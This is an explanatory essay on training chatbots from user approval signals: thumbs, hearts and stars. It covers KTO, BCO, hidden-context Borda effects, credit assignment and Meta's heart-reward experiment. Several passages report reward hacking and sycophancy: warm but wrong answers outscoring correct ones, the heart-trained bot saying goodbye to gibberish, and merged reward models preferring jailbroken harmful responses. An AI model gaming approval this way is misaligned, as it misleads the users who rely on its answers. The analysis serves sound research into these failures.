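The spreadsheet answer can be either the preferred or the rejected answer in a pair. If a second answer to the same question has 18 thumbs up and two thumbs down, matching each rating of one answer with each rating of the other gives 400 combinations. In 200 of these, the ratings are the same and neither answer wins. Of the other 200, the spreadsheet answer wins 20 (its 10 thumbs up × the second answer's two thumbs down) and loses 180 (its 10 thumbs down × the second answer's 18 thumbs up). With this 10% win rate, the training loss is smallest when the spreadsheet answer's reward is about 2.2 lower than the second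 answer's. The classifier would produce the same gap, because its scores would be 0 and log(18/2), or about 2.2. Training on pairs loses only the absolute level of the scores, so a developer cannot tell whether both answers were good or both were bad.

That result depends on using every possible pair. If the developer uses each rating only once, the spreadsheet answer loses ten pairs and wins at most two, because the second answer has only two thumbs down. The gap then shrinks to about 1.6, even though the ratings are the same.

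*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) applies this loss directly to the policy. It replaces r with a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability under the policy and its probability before training. If preferences between two answers are evenly split, the loss is smallest when the ratio of their probabilities is the same as it was before training.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

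Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a way to train a policy on binary labels without pairs or a separate reward model. They took the name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *prospect theory* holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses. KTO calls a response with a thumbs-up *desirable* and one with a thumbs-down *undesirable*. It uses these quantities:

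- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before this training.
- R = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] is the *implied reward*. It is positive if the policy has become more likely than the copy to write y.
- z₀ is the reference point, the average of R over responses that the policy itself would write. It measures how far the policy has moved from the copy overall.
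- β is a positive number that controls how soon further changes in R stop making much difference. The default is 0.1.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable examples. Both are 1 by default.

The value v of an example is λ_D σ(β(R − z₀)) if the response is desirable and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − R)) if it is undesirable. The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is the example's weight, either λ_D or λ_U.

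Calculating z₀ exactly would require the policy to write many new responses, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, average R over these pairs, and replace the average with zero if it is negative. All the examples in the batch share this estimate, and the update treats it as a constant.

### Ten thumbs up and ten thumbs down in KTO

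To see what the 20 ratings do, call the distance from the reference point z = R − z₀ and hold z₀ fixed. Let g be the gradient of log π(y|x), the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make the spreadsheet answer more likely. When R changes, σ(βz) changes at the rate βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)). The frozen copy doesn't change, so the only part of R that training can alter is log π(y|x). The gradients of the loss are therefore:

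- for one thumbs-up, −λ_D βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) g
- for one thumbs-down, +λ_U βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) g

Apart from the weights, the two have the same size, because the curve σ is equally steep at βz and −βz. Adding up all 20 gives

10(λ_U − λ_D) βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) g

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. If the weights are equal, the sum is zero and the ratings don't change the policy. If β = 0.1, z = 2 and λ_U = 1, raising λ_D to 1.5 makes the sum about −0.12g, so training makes the answer more likely. Swapping the two weights produces a step of the same size that makes the answer less likely.

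The cancellation is exact only if all 20 ratings fall in the same update. Otherwise, the policy and the reference point change between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, which leaves a small remainder.

With equal weights and an even split, the classifier's estimate moves to 0.5 from wherever it starts. In KTO the ratings cancel at any value of z, so an answer that was already very likely stays that way. The difference is larger with 11 thumbs up and nine thumbs down. The classifier settles at 0.55, while KTO keeps making the answer more likely, in ever smaller steps, and never reaches a balance point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO resolves contradictory feedback in favour of the majority when the weights are equal.

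The KTO paper presents KTO as having an advantage over DPO when preferences conflict. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour answer A over answer B and β is 0.1. The best policy under DPO multiplies the odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the original policy was 100 times as likely to write B as A, it will still write B more often after training. A KTO update always makes A more likely relative to B. But this compares where DPO ends up with the direction of a single KTO step, and DPO also moves the policy a long way towards A.

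### How a tuning choice decides the direction

Developers often have good reasons to use unequal weights. If a dataset contains n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights λ_D and λ_U so that λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) is between 1 and 1.5, which stops the more common label from dominating.

But under this rule, what happens to the spreadsheet answer also depends on how people rated everything else. In a product with three thumbs up for every thumbs down, λ_D would be between a third and a half of λ_U, so training would make the answer less likely. In a product with one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, λ_D would be 10 to 15 times λ_U, and the same 20 ratings would make the answer more likely.

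This is defensible, since an answer that half its users approve of is worse than average in the first product and better than average in the second. But if 55% of all ratings are thumbs up, the recommended range allows both outcomes. The answer becomes less likely at the lower end of the range, where λ_D is about 0.82 times λ_U, and more likely at the upper end, where λ_D is about 1.23 times λ_U.

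Ethayarajh and colleagues found their range by trial and error, using benchmark performance. In one experiment, raising λ_D from 1 to 2 lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 53.5% to 43%. They suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight when it is important to avoid harm, such as toxic output. Neither benchmark performance nor harm avoidance indicates whether users with mixed evaluations would want more answers like the one they rated.

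A developer who starts with stars also has to decide which ratings count as desirable. The simplest method Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest is to call scores above a threshold desirable and scores below it undesirable, and to give extreme scores more weight. If the threshold is three stars, a three-star rating counts for little or nothing, whether the user was indifferent or strongly liked some parts of the response and strongly disliked others.

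### Binary Classifier Optimization and later work

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces BCO, which trains the policy directly with the classifier's loss. BCO uses βR as the score in a thumbs classifier and subtracts a reference point, δ, halfway between the average scores of liked and disliked responses. The loss is −log σ(βR − δ) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(δ − βR) for a thumbs-down. If all ratings have equal weight, ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down pull the spreadsheet answer's score towards δ, whereas KTO would leave it unchanged.

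They also show that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss for the same liked and disliked responses, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on the DPO loss. For example, if the liked response scores 1 and the disliked one scores −1, the two classifier losses total 0.63, while the DPO loss is 0.13. This helps explain why training on separate thumbs ratings can achieve much of what training on pairs does.

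But thumbs up and thumbs down often come from different kinds of prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of the thumbs up will be for writing and most of the thumbs down for code. To correct for this, BCO multiplies each thumbs-down by the estimated odds that a prompt of that kind gets a thumbs-up. If spreadsheet questions usually get three thumbs up for each thumbs-down, every thumbs-down on the budget answer counts three times, and the classifier's estimate settles at 25% instead of 50%.

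It is unclear which method works better on real ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, but they got most of their binary labels by splitting preference pairs. In Jung and colleagues' test on Anthropic-HH, a public preference dataset, KTO produced about half the improvement that DPO did. Jung and colleagues derived their own "thumbs" from UltraFeedback scores, counting 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so a response with a score of 4 and one small fault was in the same group as a useless one.

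*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a "prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression", and the thumbs classifier also uses logistic regression. The shape of the loss still matters. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with the logarithmic form that a classifier uses, GSM8K performance fell by 11 percentage points. That is a reason to prefer KTO for training on maths, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to treat an answer that people both like and dislike.

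Later papers build on these methods. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds binary feedback on individual steps of mathematical reasoning, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to code, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models. All three keep the separate weights for desirable and undesirable outputs. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) modifies BCO's objective to reduce the bias caused by estimating a reference point from each batch.

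### What to do with unrated responses

So far the example has included only people who rated the answer. Suppose 1,000 people received it: ten pressed thumbs-up, ten pressed thumbs-down and 980 did nothing. The developer can count those 980 as negative, leave them out or treat their opinions as unknown.

Counting responses without feedback as negative lowers the classifier's estimate from 50% to 1%. This would do little harm to the rankings if people rated all kinds of response equally often. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a chatty reply, however much they enjoy it. A reward model that treats not copying as dislike would learn to favour factual answers over conversation.

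Leaving out the 980 unrated examples keeps the estimate at 50%, but the developer still has to correct for who chose to rate. This option doesn't work when the only button is a heart, because all the remaining examples would be positive and a classifier could reduce its loss almost to zero by predicting a heart for everything.

Peng and colleagues leave out most follow-up messages that give no clear feedback, but they first reclassify some as positive. If such a message closely resembles a nearby one in which the user was positive, they assume the user liked this response too. This added about 12,310 positive examples. They checked the assumption on 20 cases, a small sample for so many labels, and it held in 18.

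Wang and colleagues treat silence as unknown. In their model, a user either likes a response or doesn't, and either would or wouldn't act on that opinion. The developer sees a signal, such as a copy, only if the user likes the response and acts. The model estimates a, the probability that a user likes the response, and t, the probability that they would act. If there is no signal, the probability that the user nevertheless liked the response is

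a(1 − t)/(1 − at)

Suppose a is 0.5. If people act on their opinion only 2% of the time, the probability that a silent user liked the response is about 49%, so silence is almost no evidence either way. If they act 90% of the time, the probability is about 9%, and silence is strong evidence of dislike. The reward model then trains on the unrated response as liked and disliked in those proportions.

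Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are correct. But the data show only how often a signal appears, which is a × t. A signal on 1% of responses could mean that half of users liked the responses and 2% of those users acted, or that 1% liked them and all of those users acted. Distinguishing these cases requires further assumptions about how liking and acting vary between responses.

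They tested the method on public datasets of rated responses, converting the scores to liked or disliked and simulating which users would give feedback. This model would have no category for a user who left the spreadsheet answer unrated because neither thumb fitted. It would treat that user as someone who had liked or disliked the answer but hadn't said so.

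## What training loses when a mixed evaluation becomes one score

A classifier trained on ten thumbs up and ten thumbs down for the spreadsheet answer gives it an approval probability of 0.5. That number doesn't show whether the users had mixed evaluations, how they weighed tone against correctness, which of the two they noticed, or which part of the answer they were rating. Small worked examples show how each omission can mislead training. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but mostly with paid raters or automatically marked maths answers rather than ordinary users' thumbs.

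### The same 0.5 from different users

The classifier's estimate depends only on the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down. Suppose three groups of 100 users receive the spreadsheet answer:

- *Mixed*: every user scores it 4 for approval and 4 for disapproval, because they like the explanation but need December in the total.
- *Opposed*: nobody needs the yearly total. Half the users want a full explanation like this one, and half wanted only a formula.
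- *Indifferent*: every user scores it 1 and 1 and presses whichever thumb is nearer.

If the mixed and indifferent users press each thumb half the time, all three groups give about 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. The developer now tries one of two changes, with these invented but plausible results:

| Users | Approval now | After correcting the formula | After letting users choose a short or full answer |
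|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Opposed | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer who knows only the 50% can't tell which change is worth making, or whether either is. They also can't tell how many ratings it is based on, because one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down give the same 50% as a thousand of each.

Training may not require knowing the reason, though. A policy writes many versions of an answer, and some may include December. If users in the mixed group give each version 20 ratings, the corrected one will get about 19 thumbs up and the original about 10. The reward model can then learn to prefer the corrected version without anyone knowing why the original scored 0.5.

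This works only if the policy produces the corrected version often enough for people to rate it and the reward model can distinguish the two versions, which may differ by a single character in a cell range. If the policy never produces the corrected version, someone has to come up with it, and a score of 0.5 doesn't help them do that.

The formula implies that different groups of users can produce the same estimate. Measuring how often each kind of user accounts for a 0.5 in real data would require more than thumbs ratings.

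### A hidden exchange rate between aspects

Suppose the policy can write two answers to the budget question. Response A has the right formula and a neutral tone, so the user scores it +1 for correctness and 0 for warmth. Response B leaves out December but is very encouraging, so the user scores it −1 for correctness and +2.5 for warmth.

If the user weights both aspects equally and adds them up, A gets 1 and B gets 1.5. If the probability of a thumbs-up is σ of the total, users approve of A 73% of the time and B 82%. Training will therefore favour B, the answer with the wrong formula.

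The result depends on how much warmth counts relative to correctness:

| Weight of warmth, if correctness counts as 1 | Total for A | Total for B | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 73% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 73% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.75 | 73% | 94% |

The developer sees the approval rates but not the weights or the separate scores. An approval rate of 82% could also come from an answer that scores +1.5 for correctness and 0 for warmth, so a correct answer can earn the same reward as a wrong one that is warm enough to make up for the error.

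This matters more as training goes on. With equal weights, an answer that scores −3 for correctness and +5 for warmth has a total of 2 and a predicted approval of 88%, higher than either A or B. Perhaps no user has rated such an answer. People who forgive a missing month might not forgive a budget that is wrong throughout, but a reward model that learned the trade-off between warmth and correctness from small errors could apply it to large ones.

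One could reply that the user should decide how much each aspect counts. Someone who values encouragement highly is entitled to prefer B. A policy has to choose one answer, so somebody must weigh the aspects, and the person who asked may do it better than a developer with a list of criteria.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) gives this reply some support. Annotators judged legal work of deliberately varied quality, either by choosing the better of two outputs overall or by scoring outputs against a list of criteria (a rubric). Rankings from overall choices correlated with the intended order at 0.91, compared with 0.15 for rankings from rubric scores. The better output won 67% of the time with overall choices and 54% of the time with the rubric. Overall choices also took less time, a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for the rubric.

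This is strong evidence that more detailed questions don't always give better data. But the study tests whether people can recognise quality in outputs with an intended order from worse to better. A and B have no such order, because each is better in one respect. A user can sincerely choose one overall and still leave the developer unaware that the chosen formula is wrong.

### Does the weighting depend on the question?

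If how a response's strengths are weighed against its weaknesses depended only on the user, it shouldn't matter much whether a developer asked for scores or for a choice. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods. Annotators scored individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into choices and checked whether these matched the choices annotators had made directly.

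They report that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of comparisons, both for people and for GPT-3.5. For people, most disagreements were a tie in one format and a preference in the other (45% of the 500 comparisons), while outright reversals made up 14% of comparisons. When both formats gave a clear preference, the preferred response differed about a third of the time.

Even that may overstate the effect of the question, because the scores and choices did not necessarily come from the same people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority of three others, counting a tie against a preference as half a match. By the same measure, agreement between scores and choices is about 63%, so ratings in the two formats seem to differ about as much as different people's choices do.

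The researchers also suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when scoring responses than when choosing between them, but their evidence conflicts. The paper's abstract says that people gave denser responses higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing. In the worked example, however, the people choosing preferred the denser response, and the people scoring marked it down.

The team trained reward models on either GPT-3.5's scores or its choices, then used them to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the picks by choosing between responses, those from the choice-trained model beat an older OpenAI model's responses 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those from the score-trained model. When people gave scores instead, the score-trained model did slightly better. A developer could therefore conclude that either kind of feedback was better, depending on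 whether people judged the final responses by choosing or scoring.

### Which aspect the user notices

The calculation for A and B assumed that the user always considers both aspects, but users often judge an answer by whichever aspect comes to mind. Suppose a user judges correctness with probability q and warmth otherwise. They press thumbs-up if the aspect they judge is good, thumbs-down if it is bad, and choose at random if it is neutral.

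A user who judges A on correctness approves of it, and one who judges it on warmth approves half the time. B gets a thumbs-up only from a user who judges it on warmth. The approval rates are:

- for A, q + (1 − q)/2
- for B, 1 − q

The approval rates are equal when q = 1/3. If the user judges correctness 20% of the time, approval is 60% for A and 80% for B. At 50%, it is 75% for A and 50% for B. The ranking reverses even though the responses and the user's opinion of each aspect stay the same.

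The model also discards the strength of each opinion. B would get the same approval rate if its warmth were +0.1 instead of +2.5, because either is enough for a thumbs-up.

In the PRISM ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They did not ask the annotator why, but they suggest that the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

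*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, repeated its questions more systematically. Ten participants returned after three days and compared the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better.

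If every pair had been like A and B, with each response better on a different aspect, a 68% agreement rate would fit a person who judged by one aspect 80% of the time and by the other 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But ordinary mistakes could produce the same figure, so although the experiment shows that choices are unstable, especially close ones, it doesn't show that shifting attention is the cause. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. That restriction, like other consistency filters, may have removed mixed evaluations.

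Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that unstable choices are not necessarily a problem for training. If someone prefers one response in 75% of contexts, treating that 75% as a weak preference can be defensible. With enough ratings, chance differences in what people notice average out, and the approval rates show how often each aspect matters to people.

Averaging works only if raters notice errors as often as they would want to when relying on the answer. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that an annotator reading many factual claims can easily miss a false one and judge by writing style instead. Similarly, someone who doesn't understand a piece of code may judge it by how it looks.

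If users judge correctness in 50% of short answers and 20% of long ones, training will favour A's approach in short answers and B's in long ones, where errors are hardest to find. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more certain of this result. These percentages are hypothetical, and a developer would have to measure how often users notice known errors to know how serious the problem is.

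### Hidden context and the Borda count

The reward model receives the prompt and the response, but no record of which aspect the user was judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or the criterion they applied.

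They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss combines these hidden contexts using the *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here N is the number of responses and p(a, b) is the probability that a rater prefers a to b, with a tie counting as half a win. The trained reward model ranks the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

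When the loss is as low as possible, the number of wins the model predicts for each response must equal the number that response actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

This can produce a surprising winner. Add a response C that scores −2 for correctness and +1 for warmth, which makes it worse than B on both. Suppose the rater judges correctness 60% of the time and picks the response that is better on the aspect they are judging:

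| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats B in most direct comparisons, but B has the higher Borda count because it always beats C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, though it would have ranked A first without C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures puts B's score about 0.3 above A's, which predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although B wins only 40% of their comparisons.

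The form of feedback also changes how often a user has to judge correctness before A ranks above B:

| Feedback | A ranks above B if the user judges correctness |
|---|---|
| Thumbs on each response | More than 1/3 of the time |
| Choices between A and B only | More than 1/2 of the time |
| Numerical scores, averaged | More than 5/9 of the time |
| Choices among A, B and C, every pair equally often | More than 2/3 of the time |

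When giving a numerical score, the user scores whichever aspect they judge, so A averages q and B averages 2.5 − 3.5q. A user who judges correctness 40% of the time would give A the higher approval rate but choose B in a direct comparison. Psychologists have known of such *preference reversals* since 1971. People can choose one option over another and still give the rejected option a higher score (Ghafouri et al.).

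The Borda result covers comparisons, so it doesn't apply directly to a classifier trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual responses, or to regression on star ratings. It also assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that the data is unlimited, and that the reward model is free to give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Developers usually collect comparisons of responses the policy is likely to write, and one network scores all of them, so it can't set each score independently.

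Least-squares regression averages the scores instead, so a strong opinion counts for more than a weak one. The Borda count uses only a response's rank in each context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons can still give the same ranking as average scores if the variation from hidden context is independent, has the same distribution for every response and is not too unusual. The second condition fails here because A's score varies between 0 and 1, while B's varies between −1 and 2.5.

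A simulation tested the theory with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. From 0.8 upwards, an option was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, so its average value was still its number. Option 1 had the highest average value, but its Borda count was only 0.55, compared with 0.89 for option 0.79, because the safer option won more comparisons. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

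### An experiment with two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested real reward models on Anthropic-HH. For half of this dataset's comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on all the comparisons, its input doesn't include which criterion the rater used.

To see how the reward models handled a conflict between the criteria, the researchers used *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one. For harmless prompts, the researchers also measured how often each reward model picked the response that people had found more helpful.

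| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. The researchers conclude that merging the two criteria is one cause of jailbreaks. They also trained models that estimate a spread of scores for each response. In one version, the text could explain 89% of the variation for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the combined data. This drop shows the conflict between the two criteria, which a single score would hide.

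This is direct evidence that merging criteria affects a reward model. It doesn't show that the Borda count in particular was responsible, since other ways of averaging could also have produced a result between the two extremes. The researchers did not train a policy on these rewards. The raters were told to use one criterion at a time, but a chatbot user may switch between criteria or combine them without saying so.

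### One reward for every word

Even a user who weighs everything carefully usually gives one rating to the whole response. A language model writes a response in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of the response is the sum over its tokens:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here y_t is the token at position t. When training multiplies the gradient of this sum by a single reward, every token gets the same multiplier. Suppose the spreadsheet answer has 200 tokens, 12 of them in the wrong formula. A thumbs-up makes all 200 more likely, including those 12, while a thumbs-down makes the 188 that explain the budget well less likely along with the formula.

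*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a response led to its reward. *SCAR* (2025) describes it as particularly difficult in standard RLHF because the reward model scores a response only after the policy has finished writing it.

Varied samples can solve it. Suppose a clear explanation is worth one point and a right formula one point, and the policy writes each of the four combinations equally often:

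| Explanation | Formula | Reward | Difference from the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | 2 | +1 |
| Clear | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Muddled | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Muddled | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

Adding up the last column for each part gives +1 for clear explanations, +1 for right formulas, −1 for muddled explanations and −1 for wrong formulas. The rewards identify the wrong formula only when combined.

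Suppose the policy always gives either a clear explanation with the wrong formula or a muddled explanation with the right one. If users give one point for clarity and one for the right formula, both answers score 1. Neither score differs from the average, so training doesn't make the wrong formula less likely. If users give two points for clarity instead, the clear answer scores 2 and the muddled one scores 1, so training makes the wrong formula more likely.

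More samples of the same two answers would show only that clarity is worth one point more than correctness. Clarity could be worth two points and correctness one, or clarity could be worth half a point and correctness minus half a point, which would mean that users dislike right formulas. To tell which is true, the developer needs a clear answer with the right formula or a muddled one with the wrong formula.

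A few such answers may not be enough. If the policy writes 500 clear answers with the right formula and users rate 1% of them, the developer gets five ratings, too few to estimate the approval rate with a standard error reliably below 22 percentage points. Training may also make the missing combinations rarer, because the policy learns to write more of whatever already scores well.

### How much data a single reward needs

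Researchers call a single reward for the whole response *outcome supervision* and a separate reward for each step *process supervision*. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case that the single reward is enough. They estimate step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then use them as if someone had judged each step. For a response with H steps, they prove that learning from totals needs at most a power of H times as much data as learning from separate rewards.

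The proof assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step, and that the developer's set of possible reward models includes the true one. The data must also cover what the trained policy will do. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by dividing how often the new policy takes each action in each situation by how often the old policy, which produced the data, did. If the new policy writes the right formula after a clear explanation 50% of the time and the old one did so 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 100. The bound on the error grows with the square root of this ratio, so it is ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. If the old policy never wrote that combination, the ratio is infinite and the proof gives no limit on the error.

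For a language model, the situation before each token is normally the prompt and everything written so far. By the last token, this includes almost the entire response, so the data would have to cover whole responses, not just their parts. The theorem is more useful if many responses pass through the same few situations, such as "has explained the categories and is about to write the formula". Grouping responses this way would need justification.

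*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that when the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step and the data has good coverage, the number of rated examples needed for a given error grows as H⁴, where H is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires about 16 times as many examples. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate, apart from minor factors, and that it is a factor of H worse than the rate when every step has its own reward.

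Learning is much harder if a user approves only when every part of a response is right. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need a number of examples that grows as 2ᴴ, where H is the number of parts. Suppose each of ten parts has an even chance of being right. On average, only one response in 1,024 will be right throughout, and the other 1,023 will get a zero that doesn't show which part failed. With 20 parts, only about one in a million will be right throughout.

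*The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains why being able to read the whole response doesn't remove the problem. Without a judgement of each step, the only evidence that a step was wrong is a difference in the final outcomes. If users are equally likely to approve of answers with and without December, their ratings contain no evidence about the formula.

### Measurements from maths training

The clearest measurements come from maths, where developers can reward a model automatically for a correct final answer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning of three other models. They found that 20% to 40% of the responses with correct answers were *flawed positives*, meaning that they contained at least one invalid step.

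They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the final answer. Its accuracy improved, but about 30% of its correct responses were still flawed. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% with that share unchanged, flawed positives would grow from 12% to 18% of all responses. When they treated flawed positives as wrong answers, the model eventually did considerably better on a maths competition test.

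The flawed responses were also useful at first. Penalising them slowed the early gains, probably because the model could not yet produce many sound solutions and could still learn from partly sound ones. This is a good argument against rejecting every flawed response. The exact percentages are less certain, because Ding and colleagues used a language model to find the flaws, and some of the models they tried for this flagged trivial things such as unsimplified fractions.

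The opposite error occurs when a mostly good response gets a negative reward. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied a training method that samples several answers to each question, compares each reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a wrong answer the same penalty. They sampled eight answers to each maths question, made one training update from the original model, and measured how much more likely the correct answers had become.

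For some questions, the correct answers became barely more likely, or even less likely. The smallest gains tended to occur when the wrong answers were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format. In those cases, correct and incorrect answers shared many steps, so penalising the incorrect ones also held back the correct ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use search tools. A thumbs-down on the spreadsheet answer could likewise hold back a corrected version with the same explanation.

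Removing the penalties made the probability of correct answers rise much faster in many cases, but lowered average test performance by 1.3% compared with the usual method. Deng and colleagues got better results by reducing the penalty only on the tokens that were limiting that rise.

Step-by-step rewards have also beaten single rewards in a direct comparison. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on judgements of each step were better at picking a correct solution from 500 attempts than models trained on outcomes, at every amount of data tested. Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, and they think such gaps probably come from the training methods rather than from a basic lack of information in the outcomes.

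All these experiments had an answer key, which user ratings lack. A maths model gets no reward for a kind tone, but a user may press thumbs-up because of the tone and never test the formula. The experiments show that a single reward can preserve bad steps and suppress good ones, but the 30% figure can't be used to estimate how many approved chatbot answers contain a fault.

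## What happened when models were trained on user approval

A household budget can't be checked against a correct answer, so a developer who trains on user approval needs another way to tell when training goes wrong. Meta compared users' approval with predictions of what expert annotators would prefer. OpenAI's tests of a new model looked good, but the company had to withdraw it within days.

### Meta's test of heart reactions

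To see what the heart reward would do, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same chatbot. The heart reward came from the model trained on a million responses, with every missing heart counted as a 0. Each version received a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators' choices between responses. The heart reward was weighted 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

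The researchers randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
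| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the baseline version's rate of about 0.1%, a million responses would get about 1,000 hearts, compared with 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Because users were randomly assigned to versions, this is good evidence that training on hearts produced more hearts. The size of the moderate version's increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 19%, and that calculation treats every prompt as independent. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the true interval is wider and could include no increase. The aggressive version's interval, 19% to 37%, is well above zero.

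The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. The differences between scores are more informative. If the scores keep the scale of the Bradley-Terry loss used in training, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The paper's introduction describes an increase in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and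 safety", which fits the moderate version's helpfulness better than the aggressive version's.

Han and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to a fixed training budget, since more weight on hearts leaves less for everything else. Helpfulness made up 70% of the weight in the baseline version and only 54% in the aggressive one. They also found that the heart and helpfulness rewards generally rose together, so the fall doesn't prove that users gave hearts to unhelpful answers. A fourth version, with the extra 0.3 of weight given to an unrelated reward, would have shown how much of the fall came from helpfulness's smaller share.

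The conflict with safety arose because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. As a result, the heart reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to offset the remaining penalty.

### Learning to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The trained chatbots said "bye" more often than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version wished them goodbye each time. Han and colleagues say that reward hacking was visible only in that version. But in one of their examples, the moderate version answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful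 day.

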